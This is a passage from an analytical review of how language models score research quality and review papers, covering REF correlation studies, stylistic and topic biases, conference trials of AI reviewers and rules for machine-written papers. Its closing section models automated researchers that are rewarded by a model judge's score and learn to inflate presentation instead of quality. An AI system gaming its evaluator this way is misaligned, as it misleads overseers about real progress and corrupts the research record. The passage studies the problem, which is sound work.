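| Thelwall and Yaghi | ChatGPT-4o mini | Up to 200 in each of 34 fields | Department average | −0.12 (clinical medicine) to 0.78 (psychology) |
| Thelwall | ChatGPT-4o | 107,212 in 34 fields | Department average | Positive in 33 fields |
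| Thelwall and Mohammadi | 13 models | 2,780 in six health and life science fields | Department average; Thelwall's own grades | Similar for large and medium-sized models |
| Langfeldt and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58 in information science | Internal reviewers | Positive, moderate |

Bigger or more elaborate models have not helped much. Thelwall and Mohammadi found that models small enough to run on a university's own computers did about as well as ChatGPT-4o mini. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, took roughly five to ten times as long and had no clear advantage. Thelwall graded the articles himself as a second benchmark, although he is not an expert in any of the six fields. These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so they don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 could do with a full paper.

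### Compared with citations

In Thelwall's large study, ChatGPT-4o's scores had a higher correlation with department averages than long-term citation rates did in 21 of the 34 fields, and than short-term citation rates did in 26. The difference suggests that a model is most useful when citations are scarce. New papers have abstracts but hardly any citations, and philosophy papers may never have many.

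*In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (Thelwall, 2026) added a newer model, ChatGPT-5 mini, and also compared whole departments. In 31 of 34 fields, the model's average scores correlated more strongly with departments' average grades than citations did. The highest correlation was 0.905. High correlations are easier to reach for departments than for single articles, but the REF publishes department averages, so this comparison needs no substitute for the actual grades.

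Physics is the clearest exception, since citations were the better guide there. In clinical medicine, the 2024 test found an unexpected negative correlation of −0.12 for ChatGPT-4o mini. The follow-up, *Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT*, found that ChatGPT tended to score laboratory work such as genetics higher than studies of patients, relative to department averages. In 2014, citations agreed with the panels unusually well in both physics and clinical medicine, so an agency that replaced citations with model scores in every field would lose accuracy in these two.

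In other fields, the comparison may unfairly favor the models. Thelwall and colleagues tested citations against the real grades of REF 2021 articles and then deleted the grades, so nobody can test ChatGPT the same way. Department averages can't show whether an indicator distinguishes a department's best paper from its worst. Citations might be better or worse at this than a model.

The advantage for new papers is also partly inferred, because the REF 2021 articles were already several years old when companies trained these models. The training text may have shown which topics later became important, which it could not do for a paper published last week. Model scores also need some correction for age, because a raw comparison would favour recent work. In *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, Thelwall and Kurt (2024) scored articles from five years between 2003 and 2023 and found that average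 scores rose over time.

### What more runs can and cannot remove

Averaging helps because some of the variation between runs is random. Thelwall and Mohammadi compared single scores with averages of five in 16 settings, and the averages agreed better with the grades every time. The earlier formula for averaging two Italian reviewers extends to k runs. If one run correlates at c with the grade and at r with another run, their average correlates with the grade at

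c × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r)).

In Thelwall's first test, averaging 15 runs instead of using one raised the correlation with the human grades from 0.28 to 0.51. By this formula, the runs correlated with one another at about 0.25, and averaging an unlimited number of them would have raised the correlation with the grades only to about 0.56. The rest of the disagreement comes from inconsistency in the human grades and from errors that every run repeats. If a model scores surveys too low in every run, for example, averaging will not correct the error.

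Some models have almost no random variation to remove. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) tested Gemma 3 27b, a downloadable model from Google, on articles in all 34 fields. All five runs gave the same score for 95.7% of articles. Its scores correlated positively with department averages in every field, but mostly below 0.3. Even when a model's scores vary, its written reports barely differ. Langfeldt and colleagues found average similarities of at least 0.91 between ChatGPT-4o's thirty reports on the same article, on a scale where 1 means the same content, so thirty runs are far from equivalent to thirty reviewers.

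Averaging scores from different models should remove more error, provided that their biases differ. Thelwall found that ChatGPT-4o and its smaller version did better together than either did alone. But companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models probably share many errors, which averaging won't remove. Grading more papers won't remove these errors either if a department's papers share the topic or style that causes them.

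### Abstracts and full papers

Giving language models the full paper instead of only the abstract has made surprisingly little difference to how well they judge it, although the full paper would be expected to help, especially with rigour. Langfeldt and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o and its smaller version on the title and abstract, the full text, and the text without references, and no input was consistently best. Gemini also received the complete PDFs, including figures, and gave three stars in 1,657 of 1,740 runs.

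Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the score is "a guess rather than an evaluation". That seems right for scores based on abstracts, which don't give enough detail to check a statistical analysis. It is less certain for scores based on the full text. A model might examine the whole paper and still produce a ranking similar to the one based on abstracts, because a good abstract already summarises what journal reviewers have checked. Models may also have trouble finding the relevant passages in a long document.

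The written reports are better evidence than the correlations that ChatGPT-4o was guessing. It wrote an 800-word review of one 180-word abstract. It criticised another study, after seeing only the abstract, for giving too little detail about its sample and coding methods, which the full paper described. It also suggested improvements to papers it had given the top score. The human reviewers wrote less but were more specific and knew more about the field.

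The models were especially bad at recognising weak papers. In one case, the human review said the results could be useful where the study took place but were unlikely to matter elsewhere. Gemini's report credited the same paper with "international excellence". Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that authors present their topics as important, and that a model which relies on the paper has little basis for a different judgement. A reviewer from the field also draws on their own opinion of the topic.

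Giving a language model more of what authors say about their own work can make its scores less useful. Kousha and Thelwall's *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT* (2024) tested ChatGPT on impact case studies, in which universities describe the benefits of their research to society. Given the full text, ChatGPT awarded 99% of the case studies four stars in all five runs, while the experts' average score was 3.24. Its scores were more informative when it was given only the titles and summaries.

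### Style and claims of novelty

Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, tested whether difficult prose goes with higher scores. They measured difficulty by the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which rises with words per sentence and syllables per word. In a sample of 500 clinical medicine articles, this measure correlated at 0.33 with ChatGPT's scores and at 0.12 with expert grades. The expert grades were estimates by a single reader, Thelwall.

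Harder-to-read abstracts had significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of the 34 fields, but significantly higher department averages in only 9. Some of that gap arises because using department averages weakens every correlation, although it cannot turn a positive correlation into a negative one. In modern languages, abstracts with longer sentences tended to come from departments with lower grades (−0.20), while ChatGPT's scores had little or no relation to sentence length. The experts in that field may prefer clear writing, or weaker departments may happen to write longer sentences.

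In a second study, *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) searched 98,820 abstracts for 282 phrases claiming novelty, such as "a novel approach". The 17.5% that contained at least one had average ChatGPT scores 0.08 to 0.11 stars higher, depending on the broad subject area. Because the scores lie so close together, a tenth of a star could move an article well up the ranking.

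In the health and life sciences, the difference was 0.116 for originality, 0.023 for significance and 0.002 for rigour. ChatGPT therefore gave these abstracts higher marks mainly for originality. This should happen if the claims are true, since a paper that reports a new method deserves more credit for originality, but it would also happen if ChatGPT gave credit for the claims whether or not they were true.

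Separating these explanations requires changing a paper's wording without changing the research. Kousha and Thelwall describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2026) in which the models' ratings rose after the abstracts of 20 *Nature Communications* papers were rewritten. The sample is small, but the research stayed the same, so the new wording must have raised the ratings. Most other experiments of this kind use machine learning conference papers.

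### Topic, country and prestige

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, scored 73,489 health and life science articles with two downloadable models, Gemma 3 27b and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS gave high scores to articles about viruses, genes and cells, and low scores to those about surveys, patients and students. Many of these patterns also appeared within single journals, so differences in journal quality can't fully explain them.

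Thelwall's comparison of GPT-OSS and Gemma is more convincing evidence of bias than high scores for virology, because the virology papers may have been better. GPT-OSS gave relatively higher scores to research on viruses and genomes, and Gemma to research using machine learning. If neither model favoured any topic, the gap between their scores would not depend on the topic, so at least one of them must be biased, even though nobody knows the correct scores.

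A simpler explanation might be that GPT-OSS spreads its scores more widely, which would exaggerate the lead of topics that both models score highly. This can't explain all the differences, because abstracts containing the word "prevalence" tended to get low scores from Gemma but were relatively favoured by GPT-OSS. A wider spread would have had the opposite effect.

Some of the patterns may come from human judgments. The word most strongly associated with high scores was "we", and an earlier study of REF 2021 had also linked a first-person style to higher expert grades. Experts, like the model, tended to give qualitative research lower grades. A model that has learned experts' preferences will agree with their panels whether or not those preferences are fair.

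Scores also vary with the country of the first author, even when the model doesn't receive that information. GPT-OSS gave low scores to abstracts mentioning Romania or Saudi Arabia, but Thelwall had no expert grades for these articles and could not tell whether the scores were unfair. The evidence on prestige is stronger because it comes from an experiment. Kousha and Thelwall report that Howell and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT-4o mini gave identical manuscripts lower scores when they carried the name of a less prestigious institution. An agency can reduce this problem by removing names before scoring, which is easier with a model than with human experts, who may recognise the work.

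### Retracted papers

Retracted papers provide a test that doesn't depend on anyone's grades. Thelwall and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o mini score each of 217 articles thirty times. Journals had retracted some of these articles, and the others had raised serious concerns. According to *Dead Science Walking* (2026), none of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned the retractions or the concerns.

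Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, then asked three downloadable models directly about 161 widely discussed papers, all retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models identified only 12% to 18% of them as retracted. A model with web access could look up the retractions, but getting a model to notice the problems in the papers themselves would be harder. Human reviewers often miss fabricated data too, and they have almost no chance of finding it from an abstract.

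Thelwall also gave the models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether they contained "clear errors" of method. Gemma reported such errors in at least 97% of each journal's articles, and GPT-OSS in 58% to 95%. When Thelwall checked 30 articles, some of the reported errors were wrong or trivial, and only two cases seemed plausible. A model that flags nearly every article is little help in deciding which ones to mark down for rigour.

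### Generative AI in the REF

The main British study of the subject is the Centre for Higher Education Transformations' *REF-AI. Exploring the potential of generative AI for REF2029* (2025), which Research England commissioned. Richard Watermeyer, a professor of higher education at the University of Bristol, led the work with colleagues from Bristol, Swansea and Jisc, the digital agency for British universities. It examined how universities use generative AI in the REF and what staff think of it, but not whether AI-generated scores are accurate.

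In the University of Bristol's *Report reveals potential of AI to help UK Higher Education sector*, Watermeyer says generative AI could be a "game-changer" that makes assessment more efficient and fair. He says that universities already use it widely but quietly, and that many people expect panel members to use it too. Times Higher Education's *Most academics strongly opposed to using AI in REF 2029* (2025) reports that the vast majority of academics oppose its use in assessing the next REF, particularly in the humanities, though senior university staff were generally more favourable.

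The study calls for "national oversight and governance" (quoted in Research Information's *Scepticism over increased use of AI in research assessment*) rather than leaving the matter to each university. Its first recommendation, as described in HEPI's *Generative AI and the REF*, is that universities should consider setting out where staff may use these tools and requiring them to disclose that use. HEPI, a higher education think tank, also warns of a growing divide between universities that can afford to build their own tools and those that can't.

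Wonkhe's *Before we automate REF there are three issues* argues that the study paid too little attention to how biased models might affect different groups of researchers. It also notes that half the interviewees came from the Russell Group of research-intensive universities, which makes up only about 15% of the institutions that submit to the REF. Those universities may well have more experience with AI, but probably also more money for it.

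Under the REF 2029 rules, people judge the quality of research, but a university can still use a model to choose which papers to submit. A poor choice lowers the university's star ratings, though the panel still decides the grade. The effect on staff could be more serious if the model's scores also influence promotion, or if researchers start writing abstracts to suit the model.

Thelwall and his colleagues have mostly recommended using model scores to support experts. In Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd's *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025), ChatGPT-4o mini scored the statements that departments write about their research environments. Its scores correlated with the REF's grades at above 0.7 in 14 fields and between 0.6 and 0.7 in another 13. Kousha and colleagues still thought it unlikely that anyone would consider this close enough to leave the scoring entirely to the model.

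## Model reviewers tested against human reviewers

Thelwall's language models graded published papers, but journals and conferences have to judge new papers before anyone has cited them or found their mistakes. Researchers have tested model reviewers on this task by checking whether the models make the same decisions as people, whether they find real errors, and whether authors find their reviews useful. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, for example by predicting the decision correctly without offering any useful criticism.

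### How often human reviewers agree

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 70 agreement figures from 48 studies of pre-publication journal review, covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average kappa between reviewers of the same manuscript was 0.17. Pairs of reviewers in Italy's experiments reached about 0.25, but those kappas counted near misses as partial agreement.

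The leading computer science conferences review full papers and carry as much prestige as journals. Several reviewers score each paper, and an area chair weighs their reviews and recommends a decision, which ought to be more consistent than one reviewer's opinion. In 2014, the programme chairs of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, tested this by dividing the reviewers at random into two committees and having both judge the same 170 of the 1,678 submissions (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger repeat in 2021, in which the two committees disagreed on 23% of the papers.

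The overall disagreement rate looks modest because committees reject most papers, so disagreement over accepted papers is more informative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021. If both committees accepted the same share of papers, the 2021 figures put that share at about 23%. Committees deciding at random would then have disagreed on 35% of papers. The observed disagreement was also about 23%, so kappa is 1 − 0.23/0.35, or about 0.34.

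HEFCE's rule that a paper with at least 41 citations deserves four stars had a kappa of 0.35 with the REF panels, for nearly the same share of top grades. This is only loosely comparable with the NeurIPS experiments, because conference submissions come from one field and include much weaker work than the REF does. Still, those experiments are among the few that measured agreement between whole committees, and the agreement in them was no higher than that between the citation rule and the REF panels. Beygelzimer and colleagues think that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

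### The AI Scientist and its reviewer

An automated researcher can write papers faster than people can read them, so its developers need an automatic way to tell which are better. The AI Scientist, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers, uses a model reviewer for this. The first version, from 2024, ran variations on experiments, starting from code that people had supplied. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes the latest published version, which can also write its own starting code. It proposes ideas, drops those too close to existing papers, runs the experiments, writes the paper and passes it to the "Automated Reviewer".

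The Automated Reviewer gets the finished paper and the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines. It scores the paper's soundness, presentation, contribution and overall quality, lists strengths and weaknesses, and recommends acceptance or rejection. The system generates five such reviews, and the model then acts as area chair and bases a final decision on all five.

Lu and colleagues checked these decisions against those of ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which may have been in the model's training data, and a further set from 2025, which could not have been. For comparison, they used the agreement between the two NeurIPS committees of 2021. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects.

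| Reviewer | Papers | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee | NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer | ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer | ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 52% | 17% |
| Rejecting everything | ICLR 2025 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0% | 100% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs on a par with human reviewers. Kappa is about 0.3 in each of the first three rows, which supports their conclusion. But the human committee and the Automated Reviewer made opposite kinds of errors. The human committee rejected half of the papers that the other committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected.

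Wrongly accepted papers matter for an automated researcher because most of its papers are likely to be weak. If a conference would accept 10 of 100 papers, the Automated Reviewer, at its 2025 rates, would accept about 8 of those 10 and 47 of the other 90. Only 15% of its picks would then be papers the conference would accept, compared with 24% at the human rates. Very weak papers may be easier to reject than ordinary submissions, which would raise both percentages.

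Lu and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer beat the human committees on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

The model reviewer had an F1 score of 0.67 on the 2025 papers, against 0.49 for the humans. But F1 rises with the share of accepted papers in the sample, which was 44% for ICLR 2025 and less than 30% for NeurIPS. Accepting every ICLR paper would have scored 0.61, so the higher F1 is little evidence of the model's quality as a reviewer.

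Lu and colleagues then used the model reviewer's scores to show that The AI Scientist writes better papers with newer models and more computing power. However, they had validated the reviewer only on papers written by people, and it might score machine-written papers differently.

In the much smaller human test, the team sent three machine-written papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. People had picked out the most promising results at each stage but had not edited anything. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which were high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The other two papers scored too low to be accepted.

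The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, so one acceptance in three is below average, though three papers are too few to show a real difference. The team's own researchers judged that none of the three would have met the standard of the main conference, which accepted 32%. The models that wrote these papers date from 2025 or earlier, so the result is a poor guide to what automated researchers can do in late 2026.

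### Why matching human decisions is a weak test

Even a perfect reviewer would often disagree with a committee. Suppose that each committee's opinion of a paper consists of a view that all experts share plus some random error, and that both follow a bell curve. The 2021 NeurIPS results then imply a correlation of about 0.56 between the two committees' opinions. A reviewer that knew the shared view exactly would correlate with either committee at √0.56, or 0.75, and would pick about 62% of the papers that the committee accepted. A second committee picks 49%, and a random choice 23%. A test on which perfection is worth only 13 points more than an ordinary committee can't reveal much about how good a reviewer is. (Nor is the shared view necessarily right.)

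A model can also match human decisions for the wrong reasons. Careful researchers tend to write clearly and share their code, so a model could predict many decisions from these features without following the argument. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), an analysis of ICLR decisions from 2017 to 2025, links acceptance to submitting early, posting the paper publicly and sharing resources for reproducing the results. These are correlations, and a team that shares its code may well do better research. But a language model can write polished prose about a failed experiment, so a reviewer that relies on polish will probably do worst on papers written by automated researchers.

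*LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that model reviewers gave papers higher scores after a language model had revised the text, without adding experiments, based on earlier model reviews. Some of the gain was deserved, since two annotators who checked 22 papers found that the revisions had dealt with 81 of the 174 issues that rewriting could fix. Model reviewers also tended to give lower scores to papers that mainly exposed failures, risks or limitations, even when experts had rated them as highly as papers that proposed new methods.

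The best evidence that models respond to more than polish and reputation comes from finance. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that papers scored one standard deviation higher by a model were 44% more likely to appear in one of the three top finance journals within two years. The effect is small in absolute terms, about 2.9 percentage points on a base rate of 6.5%. Neither the authors' school and publication record nor the model's memory of the papers' outcomes explained the link. The useful information came from the model's judgments of correctness and exposition, though exposition is partly a matter of polish.

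Newer models still miss finer distinctions. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review the same 300 ICLR 2026 submissions, of which 100 had been accepted as talks, 100 accepted as posters and 100 rejected. All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none separated talks from posters. The human reviewers' median rating was 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for talks, but the comparison favors them because the conference used their ratings to decide which papers got a talk.

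*PRISM* (2026) found that human reviewers criticised rejected papers more severely than accepted ones, while model reviewers were about equally severe on both. But the human criticisms helped get those papers rejected, so this difference doesn't show that people are better than models at recognising quality.

### Finding errors

Planting an error in a paper gives researchers a known right answer, which studies of grades never have. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

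The largest test accompanied a trial at AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of a major AI conference. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, built a system that checks a paper for one kind of problem in each of five stages. It can run code to check the mathematics and search the web for earlier work. It then drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it. They had a language model insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference, and compared the full system with a language model prompted once for a review.

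| Kind of error | Errors planted | Found with a single request | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story (how the paper frames its problem) | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The reviewing method therefore matters a good deal, even with the same underlying model. But these figures measure only sensitivity, so a reviewer that complained about everything, as one of Thelwall's models nearly did, would score very well. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a set of 100 errors created for psychology papers. The first version of the set was useless because the models found the errors too easily. Creating harder ones required deleting text, such as a statistical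 step the analysis needed.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 29 real errors in equations or proofs, taken from 26 mathematics and computer science papers that their authors later corrected or retracted. The model found more than half of the errors with a single request per paper. The paper concludes from this that routine checks before posting would have caught these errors. That assumes authors would have distinguished the true warnings from any false ones, which the test did not count.

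Model reviewers can also find errors without lowering a paper's score much. *PaperAnchor* (2026) reports an experiment with 60 papers in which five numbers in the text contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten model reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, yet the errors lowered the average score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Some of these reviews may have quoted a number without recognising it as wrong, but the small deduction is a serious weakness either way. When the experiments and every table were missing, Claude Opus took off about 6 points, the smaller Claude Sonnet about 2.5, and the smallest model, Claude Haiku, nothing.

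Most criticisms in a review concern weaknesses rather than errors, and only a specialist can tell whether they are sound. Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three models that could inspect the papers' supplementary files and code. A criticism counted as "fully positive" if it was correct, significant and well supported.

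| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best human but raised fewer trivial points. Part of their advantage comes from the study's design, which limited each model to five criticisms, while the human reviews averaged about nine. A reviewer limited to five can leave out the minor ones. In total, the best humans' criticisms received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2's received only 259. All 82 papers were later published, so the study can't show whether a model would recognise a paper that deserves rejection.

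The scientists' ratings are uncertain. When two of them rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time, but kappa was only 0.28. Kappa was low partly because they rated few criticisms incorrect. But it was only slightly higher, at 0.31, for significance, where the ratings varied more.

A panel of models would add less than its size suggests, because two models made the same criticism about six times as often as two humans did. One model covered 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as another human would, but three models together covered only 46%. About a quarter of the models' criticisms had no human counterpart, and the scientists rated 82% of those correct. Adding one model to a human panel therefore looks worthwhile, but replacing the panel with three models would lose about half of what the humans noticed.

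### What authors and reviewers made of AI reviews

At AAAI-26, each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one AI review, clearly labelled and without a score, alongside at least two human reviews. The system wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day for under a dollar per paper, and OpenAI covered the cost. In a later survey, 53.9% of respondents judged the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated them above human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead in identifying technical errors. They also thought AI reviews were more likely than human ones to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. The most common written complaint was that AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and significance poorly.

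Authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers, probably partly because the AI reviews could not recommend rejection. Authors may find criticism easier to accept when it carries no score. Only 575 of the responses about AI reviews came from authors, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people chose whether to answer. Among reviewers and chairs, 49.4% agreed that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. AI reviews may therefore be more useful for improving papers than for deciding whether to accept them.

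A randomised trial at ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, directly measured how policies on language model use affected decisions. Kim, Deng and colleagues assigned some papers and reviewers to a policy that banned language models, and others to one that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge papers. The acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5% respectively, and the average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer.

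Because the trial compared policies, it can't show what would happen if models did the judging. Many reviewers also broke the rules they were assigned. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one forbidden use. Human decisions from 2026 are therefore no longer a purely human benchmark, and some of the agreement between a model and a conference may arise because the conference's reviewers used models themselves.

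### Machine-written papers and the strain on reviewers

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required an AI system as first author of every paper and used models as the main reviewers. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that three models scored 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. The models' average scores were 2.30 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.48. Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with the highest average scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

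Among those 79 papers, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by 0.91 points on average and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini's review described one paper as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable results. No expert read the other 174 papers, so nobody knows how many good ones the models rejected. A separate automatic check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of the submissions.

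Ordinary conferences now receive machine-written papers too, in much greater numbers. In response, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools let people produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The committee expected more mediocre papers, and talks by authors who could not answer basic questions about their own results. The document also cites ICLR, where submissions rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

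Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human. An author must also record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

The video is a clever response to a shortage of reviewers, since a bad talk is quicker to recognise than a bad proof. But it tests whether the author understands the result, not whether the result is correct or important, and a correct proof could fail review because nobody can explain it well. Naming the authors also creates a risk that reviewers may favour famous ones. The committee accepted that risk partly because it wants authors to stand behind their work.

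Submissions have risen despite the rules. The previous two conferences drew about 800 each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The public list that STOC posted in November 2026 has 1,665. To handle the load, reviewers may use language models to check proofs and earlier work, provided that they make the judgment themselves. ICML's permissive policy had a similar restriction, and more than a third of its reviewers reported violating it.

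## Whether model judges can correct automated researchers that are rewarded by score

A conference can limit how many papers each author submits, but whoever runs an automated researcher still has to decide which of its papers are worth keeping. This requires a score, which the developer may also use to train the system. Like a citation count, the score can reward something that usually accompanies good research but isn't the same thing. Britain and Italy rely on experts to notice when this happens. Automated researchers produce too much for experts to read, so developers mostly rely on other language models.

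### From indicators to reward scores

The score may be a benchmark result (performance on a fixed set of tasks), a prediction of citations or a model reviewer's grade. Developers use it to select the highest-scoring of many papers, or to train the automated researcher by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

In *IdeaReward*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for research proposals on 19,670 pairs in which one proposal counted as better than the other. Some pairs came from conference reviewers' scores, some from citation counts, and the rest from automatic methods. Peer review and citation counts, which Britain and Italy spent decades comparing, are thus both now used to reward machines.

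In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a committee of language models compares each proposed solution with the abstract of the published paper that answered the same question. The committee's score then serves as the reward for reinforcement learning. A known answer makes judging easier, but a better proposal than the published one could lose marks for being different.

The comparison with national assessment has limits. Seven years separated the 2014 and 2021 REFs, while a developer can adjust a model to a score many times a day. Human researchers are also motivated by things the assessment doesn't measure, such as curiosity and what close colleagues think of them, whereas reinforcement learning favours whatever raises the score.

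A review panel can correct a citation count because it can also read the paper. In an automated system, the model judge's grade is often the reward, so the judge serves as both the citation count and the panel, and its grades need a further check.

Machine research is easier to assess in one respect, because much of it consists of computer experiments, which anyone with the code can rerun.

### What selection does to quality

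A simple model shows what happens when a system adapts to its judge. Suppose that

score = quality + presentation + noise,

where the three parts are independent, follow bell curves and each have variance 1. Presentation stands for everything the judge rewards that doesn't make the research better, such as a confident tone or a fashionable topic. Noise is whatever changes when the same judge scores the same paper again. Quality is a hidden quantity here, and no panel measures it exactly.

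The score correlates with quality at 1/√3, or 0.58. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring paper of 100 is on average about 1.45 standard deviations (2.51 × 0.58) better than the average paper.

Now suppose the system learns to vary presentation much more, because rewriting an abstract is easier than improving an experiment. If the variance of presentation rises to 9, the correlation falls to 1/√11, or 0.30, and the gain from picking the best of 100 falls to about 0.76.

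The winning score rises from 4.3 to 8.3, even though selection now gains about half as much quality as before. Someone who saw only the scores would think the system had improved enormously. Writing more papers doesn't make up for the loss. Even the highest-scoring of 10,000 papers would be only 1.16 standard deviations above average in quality, less than the highest-scoring of 100 was before the system adapted.

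The obvious remedies for an unreliable judge are to run it repeatedly or add a second judge. The table shows the effect of these remedies when presentation has a variance of 9.

| Judging method | Correlation with quality | Gain from the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one run | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| One judge, average of very many runs | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Average of two judges that reward the same presentation | 0.31 | 0.77 |
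| Average of two judges with unrelated preferences in presentation | 0.41 | 1.02 |

Before the system adapted, averaging many runs would have raised the gain from 1.45 to 1.77. Afterwards, averaging achieves almost nothing because every run rewards the same presentation.

Real model judges seem to start out far from perfect. Xin and colleagues tested 23 existing systems on pairs of proposals, one from an accepted conference paper and one from a rejected paper. The best system chose the accepted one 62.8% of the time. If the system's ranking and the reviewers' ranking both follow bell curves, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39 between them. The true figure is probably lower because the test left out pairs with similar review scores. On pairs that differed in citations, the best accuracy was 60.6%. The judge that Xin and colleagues trained reached 67.8% on the first test and 72.4%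 on the second.

These results can only get so high, because an accepted paper does not always begin with the better idea. When people compared the proposals in 200 cases, their first choice matched the papers' outcomes 84.5% of the time.

Training can also improve the presentation of every paper equally. The papers' ranking would stay the same, so selection would work as before, but any fixed standard for acceptance would become unreliable. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an error of this kind in judging freelance work such as design, architecture and data analysis. The Center, an American nonprofit, built a model judge and set its threshold so that it accepted about the same share of projects by four older models as human evaluators did, 3.3%. It then applied the judge to projects by newer models.

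| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human results, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The Center therefore considers it useful for tracking relative progress but not for measuring how much work the models can do. There is no sign that anyone had trained the newer models on this judge's score, so a judge's standard can apparently slip even when no system is adapting to it.

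### The case for model judges

The plainest argument for model judges is their low cost. At AAAI-26, models reviewed almost 23,000 papers in less than a day for under a dollar each, so a developer could afford to have a model read everything an automated researcher writes. Besides the finished papers, this can include its code and a log of every experiment, even the failures left out of the paper. A judge with the logs could count how many attempts it took to get a good result, which a human reviewer can't tell from the paper alone.

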